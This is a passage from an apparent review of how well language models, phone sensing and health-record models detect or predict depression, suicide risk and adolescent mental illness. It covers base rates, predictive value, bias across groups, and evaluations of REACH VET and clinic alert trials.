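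Five LLMs, all small or older than today's leading models, read the transcripts and answered yes or no for each condition. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 86%, but these figures mean little without knowing how common each condition was:

| Condition | Participants who had it | Best model's accuracy | Accuracy of giving everyone the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 14.6% | 86% | 85% |
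| Anxiety disorder | 27.0% | 72% | 73% |
| PTSD | 22.5% | 81% | 77% |
| Any current disorder | 51.7% | 65% | 52% |

The highest figure, 86% for depression, is therefore about what a tool would score if it classified everyone as not depressed. The models did extract some information from the interviews, scoring between 0.16 and 0.38 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

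The models wrote a short rationale before each answer. Zhu and colleagues counted the words in GPT-4.1 Mini's rationales that related to symptoms, difficulty functioning, and coping or support. On average, rationales for missed cases contained more symptom words than those for detected cases, both for PTSD (6.3 against 4.7) and for anxiety (4.2 against 3.5). Rationales for missed anxiety cases also contained more words about coping and support (1.3 against 0.7), but for PTSD that difference was too small to distinguish from chance. One interpretation is that the model identified the symptoms but gave too much weight to signs that the person was coping.

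The word counts can't establish this, because a rationale is more text from the model and may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. A simpler explanation for the extra symptom words is that the model lists symptoms it did not find when it answers "no". In one example, the model judged someone not to be depressed and wrote that there were no clear reports of low mood, loss of pleasure or hopelessness. All three are on the researchers' list of depression symptoms, and the researchers don't describe any step for leaving out symptoms that the rationale says are absent.

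A better test would be to delete the passages about coping from a transcript, leave the symptoms in, and see whether the answer changes. Even if it did, it would be reasonable to give coping some weight, because people whose rationales mentioned more coping and support were also less likely to have a SCID diagnosis of anxiety or depression. But too much weight could lead the model to miss an illness in someone with a supportive family or a steady job.

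All five models were more accurate about depression in men than in women. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy was 91% for men and 82% for women, and Llama 3's was 89% and 72%. The gap may not reflect bias against women, because accuracy also depends on how common depression is in each group, which Zhu and colleagues do not report. If 9% of the men and 20% of the women were depressed, which would fit the overall rate, answering "no" for everyone would be right for 91% of men and 80% of women. Comparing sensitivity and specificity for each sex would show whether the models work less well for women.

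### The same words in different groups

Frequent use of "I", "me" and "my" is among the best-known signs of depression in language. Many studies have found this pattern, and psychologists often explain it by saying that depression turns attention towards oneself. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested whether the sign works equally well for Black and White Americans in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*. They compared Facebook posts with PHQ-9 scores for 868 people, half Black and half White, with similar ages and proportions of men and women in each group.

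White participants with more severe depression used "I" words more, but Black participants' use did not vary with severity. Black participants also used these words more overall, so a tool that simply counted them would tend to give Black people higher scores without detecting which of them were depressed. Expressions of worthlessness, self-criticism and feeling like an outsider also rose with severity only among White participants.

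In a study by Rai and colleagues, a model trained on White participants' posts produced scores that correlated at 0.39 with White participants' depression and 0.13 with Black participants'. Training on more varied data is the usual remedy for such a gap, but a model trained on a similar amount of text from Black participants did no better for Black participants (0.13) than the first model, and it too did better for White ones (0.20). The researchers suggest that depression may not show in Black people's posts, or that it may show in features they didn't measure, such as tone of voice.

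Models in later studies are not always more accurate for White participants. In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025), LLMs detected depression best in African American participants in every set-up. With one example in the prompt, balanced accuracy was about 84% for African American, 69% for Hispanic and 66% for White participants. Developers therefore have to measure the gap between groups again for each model and kind of text.

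The link between "I" words and depression also depends on grammar. Korean speakers often leave out "I" when the subject is obvious, and *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between "I" words and the severity of depression in Korean patients. These patients all had bipolar disorder, which may also have weakened the link. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* likewise found that "I" words mattered little. Depressed users of the Chinese site Weibo often omitted the subject, and Chinese speakers can also use "I" to express closeness to the listener.

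Even within one language, word use linked to illness can also differ between groups. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* found that young people who used more "I" words were more likely to have psychiatric symptoms. But girls used these words more than boys, so a model that relies on them might partly be detecting a user's sex.

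Differences between platforms may be larger than differences between disorders. *MATCHA* (2026) compared Chinese social media users with Twitter users who had the same four disorders. In posting times, symptoms and life events, each disorder group resembled the other groups on its own platform more than the group with the same disorder on the other platform. Culture may explain part of this, but so may the way each platform works and how researchers found the users.

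### Phone behaviour and mood in eight countries

Phone data doesn't need translating, but the same behaviour can mean different things in different places. *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models* (Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues, 2022) covers about 330,000 mood reports collected from 678 students in eight countries in autumn 2020. In Mongolia, students were at home for 90% of their positive reports but 67% of their negative ones. In Mexico, being at home had little relation to mood. British students were alone for 87% of negative reports and 68% of positive ones, while students in China and Denmark were more often alone when their mood was good. Cycling went with good moods in Denmark, where many people cycle to get around.

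Some of these differences may come from the pandemic, which kept students at home, or from the small samples, with only 24 students in Denmark and 20 in Mexico. But a model that had learned from British students to associate being alone with a bad mood would make mistakes in Denmark.

Differences between countries were only part of the problem, because models tested on new students from the same country had an average AUC of 0.51, about the same as guessing. Those tested in a new country averaged between 0.46 and 0.55. Adding half of each test student's own reports to the training data raised the average within a country to about 0.85, but models from other countries reached only 0.66 to 0.73 with the same addition. The 0.85 is probably too high, because each student supplied nearly 500 reports in four weeks and many test reports must have come within hours of a training one. Even so, training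 on a student's own reports seems to have improved predictions much more than training on other students from the same country.

### What context costs

In these studies, a sentence or two that the person wrote about their day gave the clearest gain. This is much less intrusive than months of location tracking, although a diary can also reveal things about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part. PULSE combines diaries with location, screen use, medical history and psychological traits, and sends them to a company's LLM. Removing names offers limited protection when an entry mentions a funeral on a particular day. The system also uses other participants' diary entries as comparison cases, so one patient's words can be used to assess another. A smaller LLM running on the phone could keep a person's own data there, but Wang and colleagues have not tested whether it would do as well.

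Knowing someone's group can also encourage stereotyping. Telling a model that a student is British might lead it to treat an evening alone as a bad sign, even if this student enjoys solitude. Comparison cases can create a similar risk when they come mostly from one kind of person. The 50 people in the PULSE test were 90% women and 94% White, and Wang and colleagues warn that cases from one group may be poor guides for another. A person's own history is safer evidence where it exists. Developers still need to record race, sex and language to check whether a tool works equally well for everyone, but they don't have to give that information to the model.

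False reassurance is the hardest risk to avoid, because many events that explain a change in behaviour also make depression more likely. A new baby explains a mother's broken sleep, but she may also have postnatal depression. A tool that cancels its alert because of the baby would miss her. It would be safer to use the information to choose the next question. The Edinburgh scale, for example, includes a question about whether new mothers have been so unhappy that they have had difficulty sleeping. A mother who sleeps badly only because her baby wakes her can answer no.

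## From risk score to decision when the outcome is rare

Most alerts for suicide and self-harm are false, even from a fairly good model, because so few people have these outcomes. A false alert does little harm if it only prompts a follow-up question, but much more if it leads to an unnecessary hospital admission, so a clinician needs to know how likely an alert is to be right before acting on it.

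### How rarity lowers predictive value

Prevalence is the share of a population who have the outcome. The tool correctly flags a share of the population equal to sensitivity × prevalence, and wrongly flags a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Positive predictive value is the first share divided by the total:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

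Dividing the first share by the second gives a shorter form, in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before it × positive likelihood ratio

The positive likelihood ratio, sensitivity / (1 − specificity), is how many times more often the tool flags people who have the outcome than people who don't. The invented depression tool described earlier had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so its ratio is 80/10, or 8. With 100 depressed people and 900 others, the odds of depression before a flag are 1/9. A flag multiplies those odds by 8, giving 8/9, which is a probability of 47%, the same figure as before.

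A tool with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% has a likelihood ratio of 10, so a flag multiplies the odds of the outcome by 10. About 2% of people who leave hospital after treatment for self-harm die by suicide within a year. For them, a flag raises the odds from 0.0204 to 0.204, a probability of about 17%. In the general population, where about 0.01% die by suicide in a year, the same flag raises the risk to only about 0.1%. Among a million people, the tool would flag 50 of the 100 who would die by suicide within a year, along with about 50,000 others.

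### What 53 studies found

Real models come close to a ratio of 10. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm.

| Outcome and type of study | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Positive predictive value |
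|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Either, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |

The predictive values assume the average yearly rates in the cohort studies, which were 0.7% for suicide, 2.1% for self-harm and 1.6% for either.

The highest AUC and sensitivity come from case-control studies, which start with people known to have harmed themselves and choose others for comparison, often in equal numbers. This design tends to overstate accuracy. One study, for example, compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people, and telling those two groups apart is much easier than picking out patients at risk in a clinic. Cohort studies follow a whole group of patients, as a real service would, and their models missed more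 than half of cases.

When the outcome is rare, a specificity of around 95% is weak evidence that a model is good, because flagging 5% of people gives about that specificity however good or bad the model is. When a study reported several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flagged the 5% of people with the highest scores. Of the people not flagged, 99% did not die by suicide, but a tool that flagged nobody would reach 99.3% on the same measure.

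The studies were also weak, with only three of the 53 at low risk of bias. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate to screen patients or to decide who should get intensive treatment, and no better than the risk questionnaires that clinicians have used for decades. They would consider a flag reliable enough only with a likelihood ratio of at least 50 where the yearly risk is 6.5% or more, or at least 20 where it is 16% or more. Many decisions concern a shorter period, when the risk is lower. Staff discharging a patient need to know about the next few weeks, and although about 6.5% of people leaving a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, only 2.1% do so within four weeks.

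Spittal and colleagues recommend offering all patients treated in hospital for self-harm an assessment of their needs, treatment for risk factors that can change, and aftercare that trials have shown to work. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence also advises against using prediction models for these patients, although *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* notes that the evidence review behind this advice included only two studies. Clinicians can't rely on their own predictions instead, since Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) report in *Suicide risk assessment* that clinical judgement is not accurate enough to predict suicidal behaviour.

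### When a weak prediction is still worth acting on

A model with a low predictive value can still be useful. If the response is cheap and harmless, such as a phone call, it may be worth making many unnecessary calls to reach one person in danger. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which contacting and following up flagged patients could be cost-effective with a sensitivity of 17% and a specificity of 95%. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, needed a sensitivity of 36%. The pooled cohort results exceed both figures.

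Spittal and colleagues reply that most people who go on to harm themselves would score below the threshold and miss help that might have worked. They would rather offer help to everyone. This is practical for patients already in hospital after self-harm, but a health service with millions of patients can't phone them all every month.

Net benefit is a way to compare these options. It subtracts the harm of false alarms from the benefit of cases found:

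net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

Here n is the number of people and p is the lowest risk at which the response seems worthwhile. A doctor who would act on a 10% risk but no lower values finding one case as much as avoiding nine false alarms, so each false alarm subtracts one ninth of a found case.

Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide*, developed a model for people in the Australian state of New South Wales who had been prescribed methadone or buprenorphine for opioid dependence. In an average month, 46 of about 28,000 people died by suicide or needed hospital care for self-harm. At a threshold of 0.15%, the model flagged about 5,167 people and found 69% of the cases, or about 32. That threshold treats one case as worth about 666 false alarms. Multiplying net benefit by 28,000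 expresses it in cases per month:

| Who gets the response | Cases found | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 46 | 27,954 | 46 − 42 = 4 |
| People the model flags | 32 | 5,135 | 32 − 8 = 24 |

The model is the best of the three options, even though fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. Its advantage is probably somewhat smaller in practice, because its training data included records from the test year.

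The answer depends on how staff respond to the score. Suppose they gave the same 5,167 people a treatment so burdensome that it is worthwhile only at a risk of 5% or more. One case would then be worth 19 false alarms, and the net benefit would be 32 − 270, or −238, much worse than doing nothing. Decision-curve analysis repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds, so that services considering different responses can each look up the result for their own threshold. In the German study of young adults' functioning, no model did better than treating nobody in this kind of analysis.

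Choosing a value for p involves assuming how much the response helps. Researchers can find out whether it does help only by using a model in a real service and recording what happens to the patients.

### Outreach to veterans at high risk

The largest such service is REACH VET, run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) since 2017. Every month, a model estimates each VA patient's suicide risk from 61 variables, such as diagnoses, medication, past suicide attempts and use of healthcare. It flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each facility. A coordinator there notifies the patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's care and contacts them. Government Executive (2025) reports that staff have no script for these conversations. They tell veterans they have been identified as being at elevated risk, offer support and ask what would help.

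Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, reconstructed the model's scores for five months of 2018. On average, 179 of about 6.3 million patients died by suicide in the 30 days after scoring. The 6,276 flagged patients died by suicide at about 19 times the rate of the others, but that was only 3.4 deaths a month, or about one in 1,850 people flagged. Even a perfect model that flagged this many patients could not have exceeded a predictive value of about 3%, because the number flagged was about 35 times the total number of suicides.

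The model did not flag the patients who accounted for 98% of suicides within 30 days, so even if outreach had prevented every suicide among flagged patients, the total would have fallen by only about 2%. The model was better at identifying patients who would either attempt suicide or die by it. About 5.2% of flagged patients did so within 30 days, but 85.5% of these events were among unflagged patients.

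*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared patients flagged during the programme with patients the model would have flagged in 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed. Simply comparing flagged patients before and after outreach would not have shown whether the programme helped, because people enter the highest-risk group when they are doing especially badly, and many would improve anyway. The study also followed patients just below the cut-off in both periods, to allow for other changes in VA care. It covered 173,313 people.

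The table shows how the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt changed between the six months before they entered a risk group and the six months after.

| Period | Highest 0.1% of risk | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| During the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

Recorded attempts fell sharply in the highest-risk group even without the programme. The programme might explain the gap between the two differences, which is 2 percentage points. McCarthy and colleagues put it at 5 points after adjusting for age and sex. The groups were so alike in age and sex that this adjustment should have barely changed the estimate, so the smaller figure seems safer.

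Care for flagged patients changed modestly. They completed about 0.3 more outpatient appointments each over six months, but the number of outpatient mental health visits did not clearly change. They also had slightly fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. Among those without a recent safety plan, which sets out how to cope with a suicidal crisis, the share who received one rose by about 8 percentage points after adjustment.

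There was no sign of fewer suicides. Because deaths are rare and six months is a short time, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the follow-up to two years and included patients flagged up to June 2021. They report hazard ratios, which compare death rates. A value below 1 would mean that the programme was associated with a lower death rate. For suicide, the ratio was 1.18 at six months, 1.25 at one year and 0.92 at two years, and none differed clearly from 1. The two-year result is compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter. To detect a 10% change over one year, the researchers would have needed about 1.4 million patients, more than five times as many as they had.

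REACH VET may therefore have reduced suicide attempts, but neither study shows that it saved lives. Dent and colleagues suggest that outreach may work less well for the people most likely to die, who tend to be older, are more often men and use more lethal methods. Staff also had to learn to use the system. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that they tried to contact 43% of flagged patients in March 2017 and reached 74% of those, so more than two-thirds of the people on the first lists were never reached. By September 2021 they were trying to contact 99% and reaching 89% of those. Both studies included some patients flagged in the early months, which would make any benefit look smaller.

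The VA replaced the model with REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes the new version, which uses 650 predictors and data on more than 7 million veterans. It finds more cases than the old model and performs similarly across demographic groups. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that it also includes military sexual trauma and violence by a partner. Both raise the risk of suicide among women veterans, and the old model left them out. But flagging patients more accurately will save lives only if the outreach to them works, and no version can score people who don't use the VA. The American Legion (2026) reports that more than 60% of veterans who die by suicide had received no VA care in the previous two years.

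### Pop-up alerts in neurology clinics

REACH VET has staff whose job is to follow up each name. Many hospitals would instead show the risk score to whichever doctor is seeing the patient, who may be busy with something else. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee tested this approach with a model that uses routine records to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) had first run the model on 77,973 patients without showing clinicians the results. The model performed well overall, but its accuracy varied between clinical settings.

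The trial then took place in the hospital's neurology clinics, which did not routinely ask all patients about suicide. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned two kinds of alert to 596 visits where the patient's predicted risk was 2% or more. One was a window that popped up on the clinician's screen. The other was the words "elevated suicide risk score" in a panel beside the patient's record, which the clinician had to notice.

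| | Pop-up | Note in the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment recorded in the patient's notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up changed what clinicians did. In the previous year, they had recorded an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with similar scores. But they ignored the pop-up or decided against an assessment more than half the time, and only about half of those who chose to assess the patient recorded doing so. Some may have asked about suicide without writing it down, and others may have selected the assessment option just to close the window.

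The trial can't show whether the alerts prevented harm, because it was too small, every visit had some form of alert, and the hospital recorded no suicide attempts in either group over the next 30 days. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, so about 19 of the 561 patients would have been expected to attempt suicide. Vanderbilt may not have known about some attempts treated at other hospitals, but a gap this large suggests that the model greatly overestimated risk in these clinics. If so, patients flagged at the 2% threshold were at much lower risk than intended.

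A larger trial will measure suicide attempts directly. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes how mental health clinics in three US health systems will start using a model at different times, in random order. Clinics that have not yet started serve as the comparison. The main outcome is the number of attempts, fatal or not, within 90 and 180 days of a visit.

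In these clinics, patients usually get a full risk assessment only if they report suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9. A high score from the model should prompt one even if the patient denied having such thoughts or skipped the question about them. This could matter a great deal because McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides in VA data were among patients whose answer to that question had not indicated suicidal thoughts. The model does not recommend a treatment, partly because patients and clinicians feared that a risk score might lead to coercion.

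### How clinicians' responses change the result

Clinicians who see many false or irrelevant alerts start to dismiss them without reading them, which is known as alert fatigue. Pop-ups get more attention than passive notes but also interrupt more, so a hospital that used them for every risk would soon lose that advantage. The Vanderbilt model flagged only 8% of visits, which limited the burden. Not repeating alerts about the same people also reduces it. In the Australian study, leaving out anyone flagged the month before cut the monthly list from about 5,167 people to 450. But a clinician who ignored the first alert about a patient would then not get a second one.

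Clinicians can also rely on a model so much that they take the absence of an alert to mean a patient is safe, and they may then stop asking questions they would otherwise ask. This would be dangerous, because nearly all the suicides in the VA figures were among unflagged patients. Spittal and colleagues worry that risk assessment can be "falsely reassuring" and distract services from seeing every patient promptly and arranging follow-up.

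In the Vanderbilt trial, when the alert was only a note in the panel, clinicians recorded an assessment in 4% of visits, half the rate of the year before. They may have got used to pop-ups and assumed that a patient without one was at low risk, but the researchers did not set out to test this.

Successful outreach creates another problem because it changes the data. Suppose 1,000 patients share a set of warning signs, and 50 of them (5%) would attempt suicide without help. A model flags all 1,000, and outreach prevents 20 of the attempts. The records now show 30 attempts, so the model appears less accurate than it was. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it will learn that the signs carry a 3% risk. If the threshold for flagging is 4%, the model will stop flagging such patients, they will no longer get outreach, and attempts will go back up to 50.

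Harris and colleagues acknowledge that outreach may have prevented some events they would otherwise have counted, but think this made little difference because the programme had little measurable effect on outcomes. The same reasoning applies to REACH VET 2.0. Its data, from 2016 to 2019, include patients who had already received outreach, but these were a tiny fraction of the 7 million. The distortion would be greater for a programme that reached more people or worked better.

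Hospitals can reduce the problem by recording who received outreach and when, so that a retrained model can account for it. They also need some data on what happens to high-risk patients without the programme, but withholding help to get it is hard to justify. A trial like that of Stumbo and colleagues can avoid this difficulty by collecting the data from clinics that are still waiting to start the programme.

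## How well models predict mental illness in children and adolescents

Most of the models described so far were trained on data from adults, and they may not work on children. In the antipsychotic trials that Chekroud and colleagues compared, no model predicted better than chance when it was trained on the trial of teenagers and tested on any other single trial, or the other way round. Yet early prediction could do the most good in this age group. *Digital Phenotyping for Adolescent Mental Health* (Kadirvelu, Bellido Bel and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that over 75% of mental disorders emerge before the age of 25, and that only 18% to 34% of young people with significant symptoms seek professional help.

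### What changes with age

Under the DSM, clinicians can count irritability in place of low mood when they diagnose major depression in children and adolescents, so a model trained to detect sadness in adults could miss a 12-year-old who is mostly angry. Matar, Lossio-Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing additional variance in impact of adolescent depression from free text*, note signs that adolescents also differ from adults in how questionnaires measure their symptoms and how they respond to treatment, although most participants in depression research are adults.

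Healthy teenagers' behaviour also changes as they get older. They tend to go to bed later, and many spend more time out with friends or alone in their rooms. A tool that compared a 14-year-old with her own records from age 12 would find many changes that were a normal part of growing up.

Many disorders have also not appeared yet at this age, so the label "healthy" is provisional. Suppose a study follows 12-year-olds for two years, and one of them develops bipolar disorder at 19. The researchers will have recorded that child as healthy, so a model trained on their data learns to treat the child's early signs as harmless. If the model flags the child anyway, the researchers will count it as a false alarm.

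Researchers also have to decide whose answers to use. A parent may notice arguments and missed school but not know about a teenager's suicidal thoughts, while a young child may struggle to judge how often something happened over two weeks. A model trained on parents' answers therefore predicts something different from one trained on children's. Matar and colleagues analysed depression questionnaires from 153 adolescents and 106 parents.

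### Questionnaires from 11,000 American children

Many known factors make mental illness more likely in adolescents, such as abuse or a parent's illness. *Predicting the onset of mental health problems in adolescents* points out that each raises the risk only slightly and can't predict what will happen to an individual. A model can combine them, but it needs data from many children. The largest source is the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which has followed more than 11,000 children across the United States.

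Hill, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of mental health risk in adolescents*, trained neural networks to predict which children's mental health would become much worse within a year. They measured mental health with the p-factor, a single score for a child's overall level of difficulties, including anxiety, low mood and behaviour problems. They divided the children into four risk groups by this score and counted a child as much worse if the child moved into the highest group by the following year.

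A network that used the children's current symptoms reached an AUC of 0.84, and one that used possible causes instead, such as poor sleep, family conflict and stressful experiences, reached 0.75. Dolan (2025), in *Artificial intelligence predicts adolescent mental health risk before symptoms emerge*, mistakenly calls these AUCs accuracy scores. The first network ranks children well, but an AUC of 0.84 does not mean that it classifies 84% of them correctly.

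An AUC alone doesn't show how many alerts would be right, but an example gives a rough idea. Suppose 50 of 1,000 children move into the highest group within a year, and the scores of those 50 and of the other 950 follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that wrongly flags 20% of the 950 gives 190 false alarms. With an AUC of 0.84, it would catch about 36 of the 50, and about 16% of all alerts would be right. With an AUC of 0.75, it would catch about 27, and about 12% of alerts would be right. That might be enough to justify asking a family a few more questions, but not to start treatment.

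The second network had a lower AUC, but its result is in some ways more interesting because it predicted without the children's current symptoms. A child who already has many symptoms needs only a few more to enter the highest group, so the first network can do well by finding children close to the threshold. However, the second network's strongest predictor was disturbed sleep, which is also a symptom of depression and anxiety, so its predictions may still partly reflect current symptoms.

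Hill told Dolan that the finding on sleep is hopeful because treatment can improve sleep but can't change a child's family history. This is a good reason to run a trial, but the finding doesn't yet show that better sleep would prevent illness, because the same developing disorder could cause both the poor sleep and the later symptoms.

*Mapping multimodal risk factors to mental health outcomes* (2025), a Washington University study of 11,552 children from the same cohort, found a different leading predictor. Social conflict, especially fighting in the family and damage to a child's reputation among peers, mattered most for both current symptoms and later outcomes. A child's sex was also important for predicting long-term outcomes. The two studies' findings may be compatible, because children in families that fight a lot may also sleep badly, and a model can make much the same prediction from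 either fact.

The best Washington University models explained at most 40% of the variation in scores between children. At 40%, the typical error is only about 23% smaller than if every child were given the average score. The models predicted scores, so neither percentage is the share of alerts that would be correct.

Brain scans were of little use in either study. Hill and colleagues found that adding them did not improve the predictions, and in the Washington University study they were consistently the least informative kind of data. In the German study of young adults, questions also predicted better than scans, but the study had scans from only 124 people. With a sample of more than 11,000, researchers are much less likely to have missed a useful signal by chance. A clinic could therefore leave out brain scans, which are the most expensive part of the assessment.

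Both studies used the ABCD cohort, so neither shows how well a model would work outside it, and they aren't independent tests of each other. Hill told Dolan that young people who seek help may differ systematically from the general population, and that researchers must test the model in clinics before anyone uses it widely. The team was applying for money to run those tests in North Carolina.

### How children talk about stress

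*Natural language processing of youth speech predicts psychopathology across adolescence* (Antonacci, Giampetruzzi and colleagues, 2026) is a much smaller study with a longer follow-up. The researchers analysed interviews in which 204 children aged 9 to 13 talked about stressful events, such as accidents, bullying and their parents' divorce. None of the children had a diagnosis then. When the researchers assessed them again four or six years later, about 41 (20.1%) had a mood or anxiety disorder.

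Experts had already rated how much stress each child had been through as a single number. Stanford (2026) reports that the researchers thought this number lost much of what was in the recordings, so they analysed the transcripts in four ways. They counted categories of words, such as pronouns and prepositions. They scored individual words by how distinctive they were of each child, as Hansen and colleagues did with clinical notes. They also looked for topics, meaning groups of words that tend to occur together, and used a neural network called RoBERTa to convert each sentence into 768 numbers that represent its meaning.

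The children who later had more symptoms of anxiety and depression tended to use more prepositions and other small connecting words, more "I" words, and more words expressing certainty. Antonacci and colleagues found that language explained 16.2% of the variation in later symptom scores, compared with 7.0% for a baseline model that used the experts' stress rating and facts such as age and sex. They calculated the 16.2% figure by cross-validation within the same 204 children.

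The announcements made the results sound much stronger. Stanford's announcement, which Neuroscience News reprinted as *AI Models Analyze Children's Speech to Predict Future Mental Health*, describes the models as "very accurate" at predicting who developed a condition, and better than a panel of human experts. *A child's language may predict the arrival of depression and anxiety disorders* (2026), from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the work, reports that the models surpassed "gold-standard risk indicators".

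A peer reviewer asked for the figures a clinic would need to judge this, and the researchers put them in the paper's supplement. The AUCs and shares of correct alerts below come from that supplement, and the numbers of children are calculated from the reported sensitivity and specificity.

| Information used | AUC | Children correctly flagged (of 41) | False alarms (of 163) | Alerts that were right |
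|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: stress rating, age, sex and similar facts | 0.704 | 26 | 47 | 36% |
| Baseline plus word categories | 0.732 | 28 | 46 | 38% |
| Baseline plus individual words | 0.735 | 32 | 62 | 34% |
| Baseline plus topics | 0.709 | 26 | 48 | 35% |
| Baseline plus sentence meaning | 0.729 | 28 | 45 | 38% |

Sentence meaning helped the model find two more children and avoid two false alarms. The model with the highest AUC found six more children but also raised 15 more false alarms. In every version, more than 60% of alerts were wrong. The supplement describes the improvements as "modest". The 95% confidence intervals for AUC are wide, at 0.616 to 0.785 for the baseline and 0.649 to 0.814 for the best language model. The researchers chose each threshold to suit these children, so the model would probably do somewhat worse on others.

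The claim about doubling the explained variation is correct, but it concerns symptom scores, and a correlation with symptoms can improve without much change in who meets the threshold for a diagnosis. The comparison with human experts is misleading because the experts rated how severe each child's stress had been and were not asked to predict which children would become ill. The models in the table also used that rating, along with the language. However, three of the four kinds of language feature were significantly related to later diagnoses, while the stress rating was not.

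The supplement also suggests that the sentence model may have learned partly from the interviewer's words. It lists the 100 sentences that the model linked to the highest risk and the 100 it linked to the lowest. Many are clearly a child's, including descriptions of being punched or of a whole school turning against them. Others appear to be the interviewer's. The high-risk list includes "Okay, and what happened?" and "Okay, and when was that?", and the low-risk list includes a question about antidepressants, stimulants and lithium.

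The models trained on DAIC-WOZ had the same weakness. When a child reports an event, the interviewer asks what happened, so these follow-up questions may partly reveal how many bad things the child has been through. Stanford's announcement describes mentions of therapists and counsellors as one of the strongest signs of resilience. But the interviewers had a standard question about whether the child had seen a counsellor or psychiatrist, and several of the low-risk sentences resemble it. Repeating the analysis with only the children's words would show how much the interviewers' questions affected the results.

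Children in an ordinary school would also be less likely than those in this study to develop a disorder within the period. If 10% of them did, and the sentence model kept its sensitivity and specificity, about 22% of its alerts would be correct. Ian Gotlib, the study's senior author, said the next step is to test the models on a larger dataset.

### Two weeks of phone data from London pupils

Kadirvelu and colleagues tried to detect mental health problems that pupils already had. They recruited 103 pupils with an average age of 16 from three London schools. The pupils filled in questionnaires on emotional and behavioural difficulties, sleep, eating and suicidal thoughts, then used an app called Mindcraft for two weeks. Each day, the app asked them to rate things such as mood, loneliness and negative thinking from 1 to 7. With the pupils' permission, it also collected sensor data, which the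 researchers turned into 92 features.

Phone data vary a lot from day to day, so the researchers first trained a neural network to recognise what was typical of each pupil. They showed it three days at a time: an anchor day from one pupil, another day from the same pupil, and a day from someone else. The network places each day at a point in an abstract space, and training reduces this quantity:

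loss = max(0, distance to same pupil's day − distance to other pupil's day + 1)

The loss is zero when the anchor is at least 1 unit closer to the same pupil's other day than to the other pupil's day. After many such comparisons, each pupil's days form a cluster. A second, small network then learned to predict questionnaire results from a day's position, and the researchers averaged its predictions over each pupil's days.

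This extra training raised average balanced accuracy slightly, from 65% to 67%, compared with 64% for a standard method based on decision trees. Because it trains the network to ignore differences between one pupil's days, the approach suits screening but would be poor at detecting that someone was getting worse.

In the main analysis, the researchers tested the model on each of the 67 pupils who supplied both ratings and sensor data, after training it on the others. They later recruited 90 pupils from five more schools and tested the model on 45 of them.

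| Problem | Balanced accuracy, first pupils | Alerts that were right, first pupils | Balanced accuracy, later pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional and behavioural difficulties | 71% | 53% | 72% |
| Insomnia | 67% | 52% | 63% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 77% | 64% | 63% |
| Eating disorder risk | 70% | 52% | 63% |

These shares of correct alerts are higher than those for suicide prediction in adults, mainly because the problems were common. For each problem, between 30% and 37% of the 103 pupils counted as high-risk. Pupils counted as high-risk for suicidal thoughts if thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves had bothered them at all in the past two weeks. In one set of results, the model flagged 28 pupils, 18 of them correctly, and missed five who were high-risk.

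Accuracy also fell most for that outcome among the later pupils. If sensitivity and specificity were both 63% in that group, and about a third of the pupils again had such thoughts, fewer than half of the alerts would be right.

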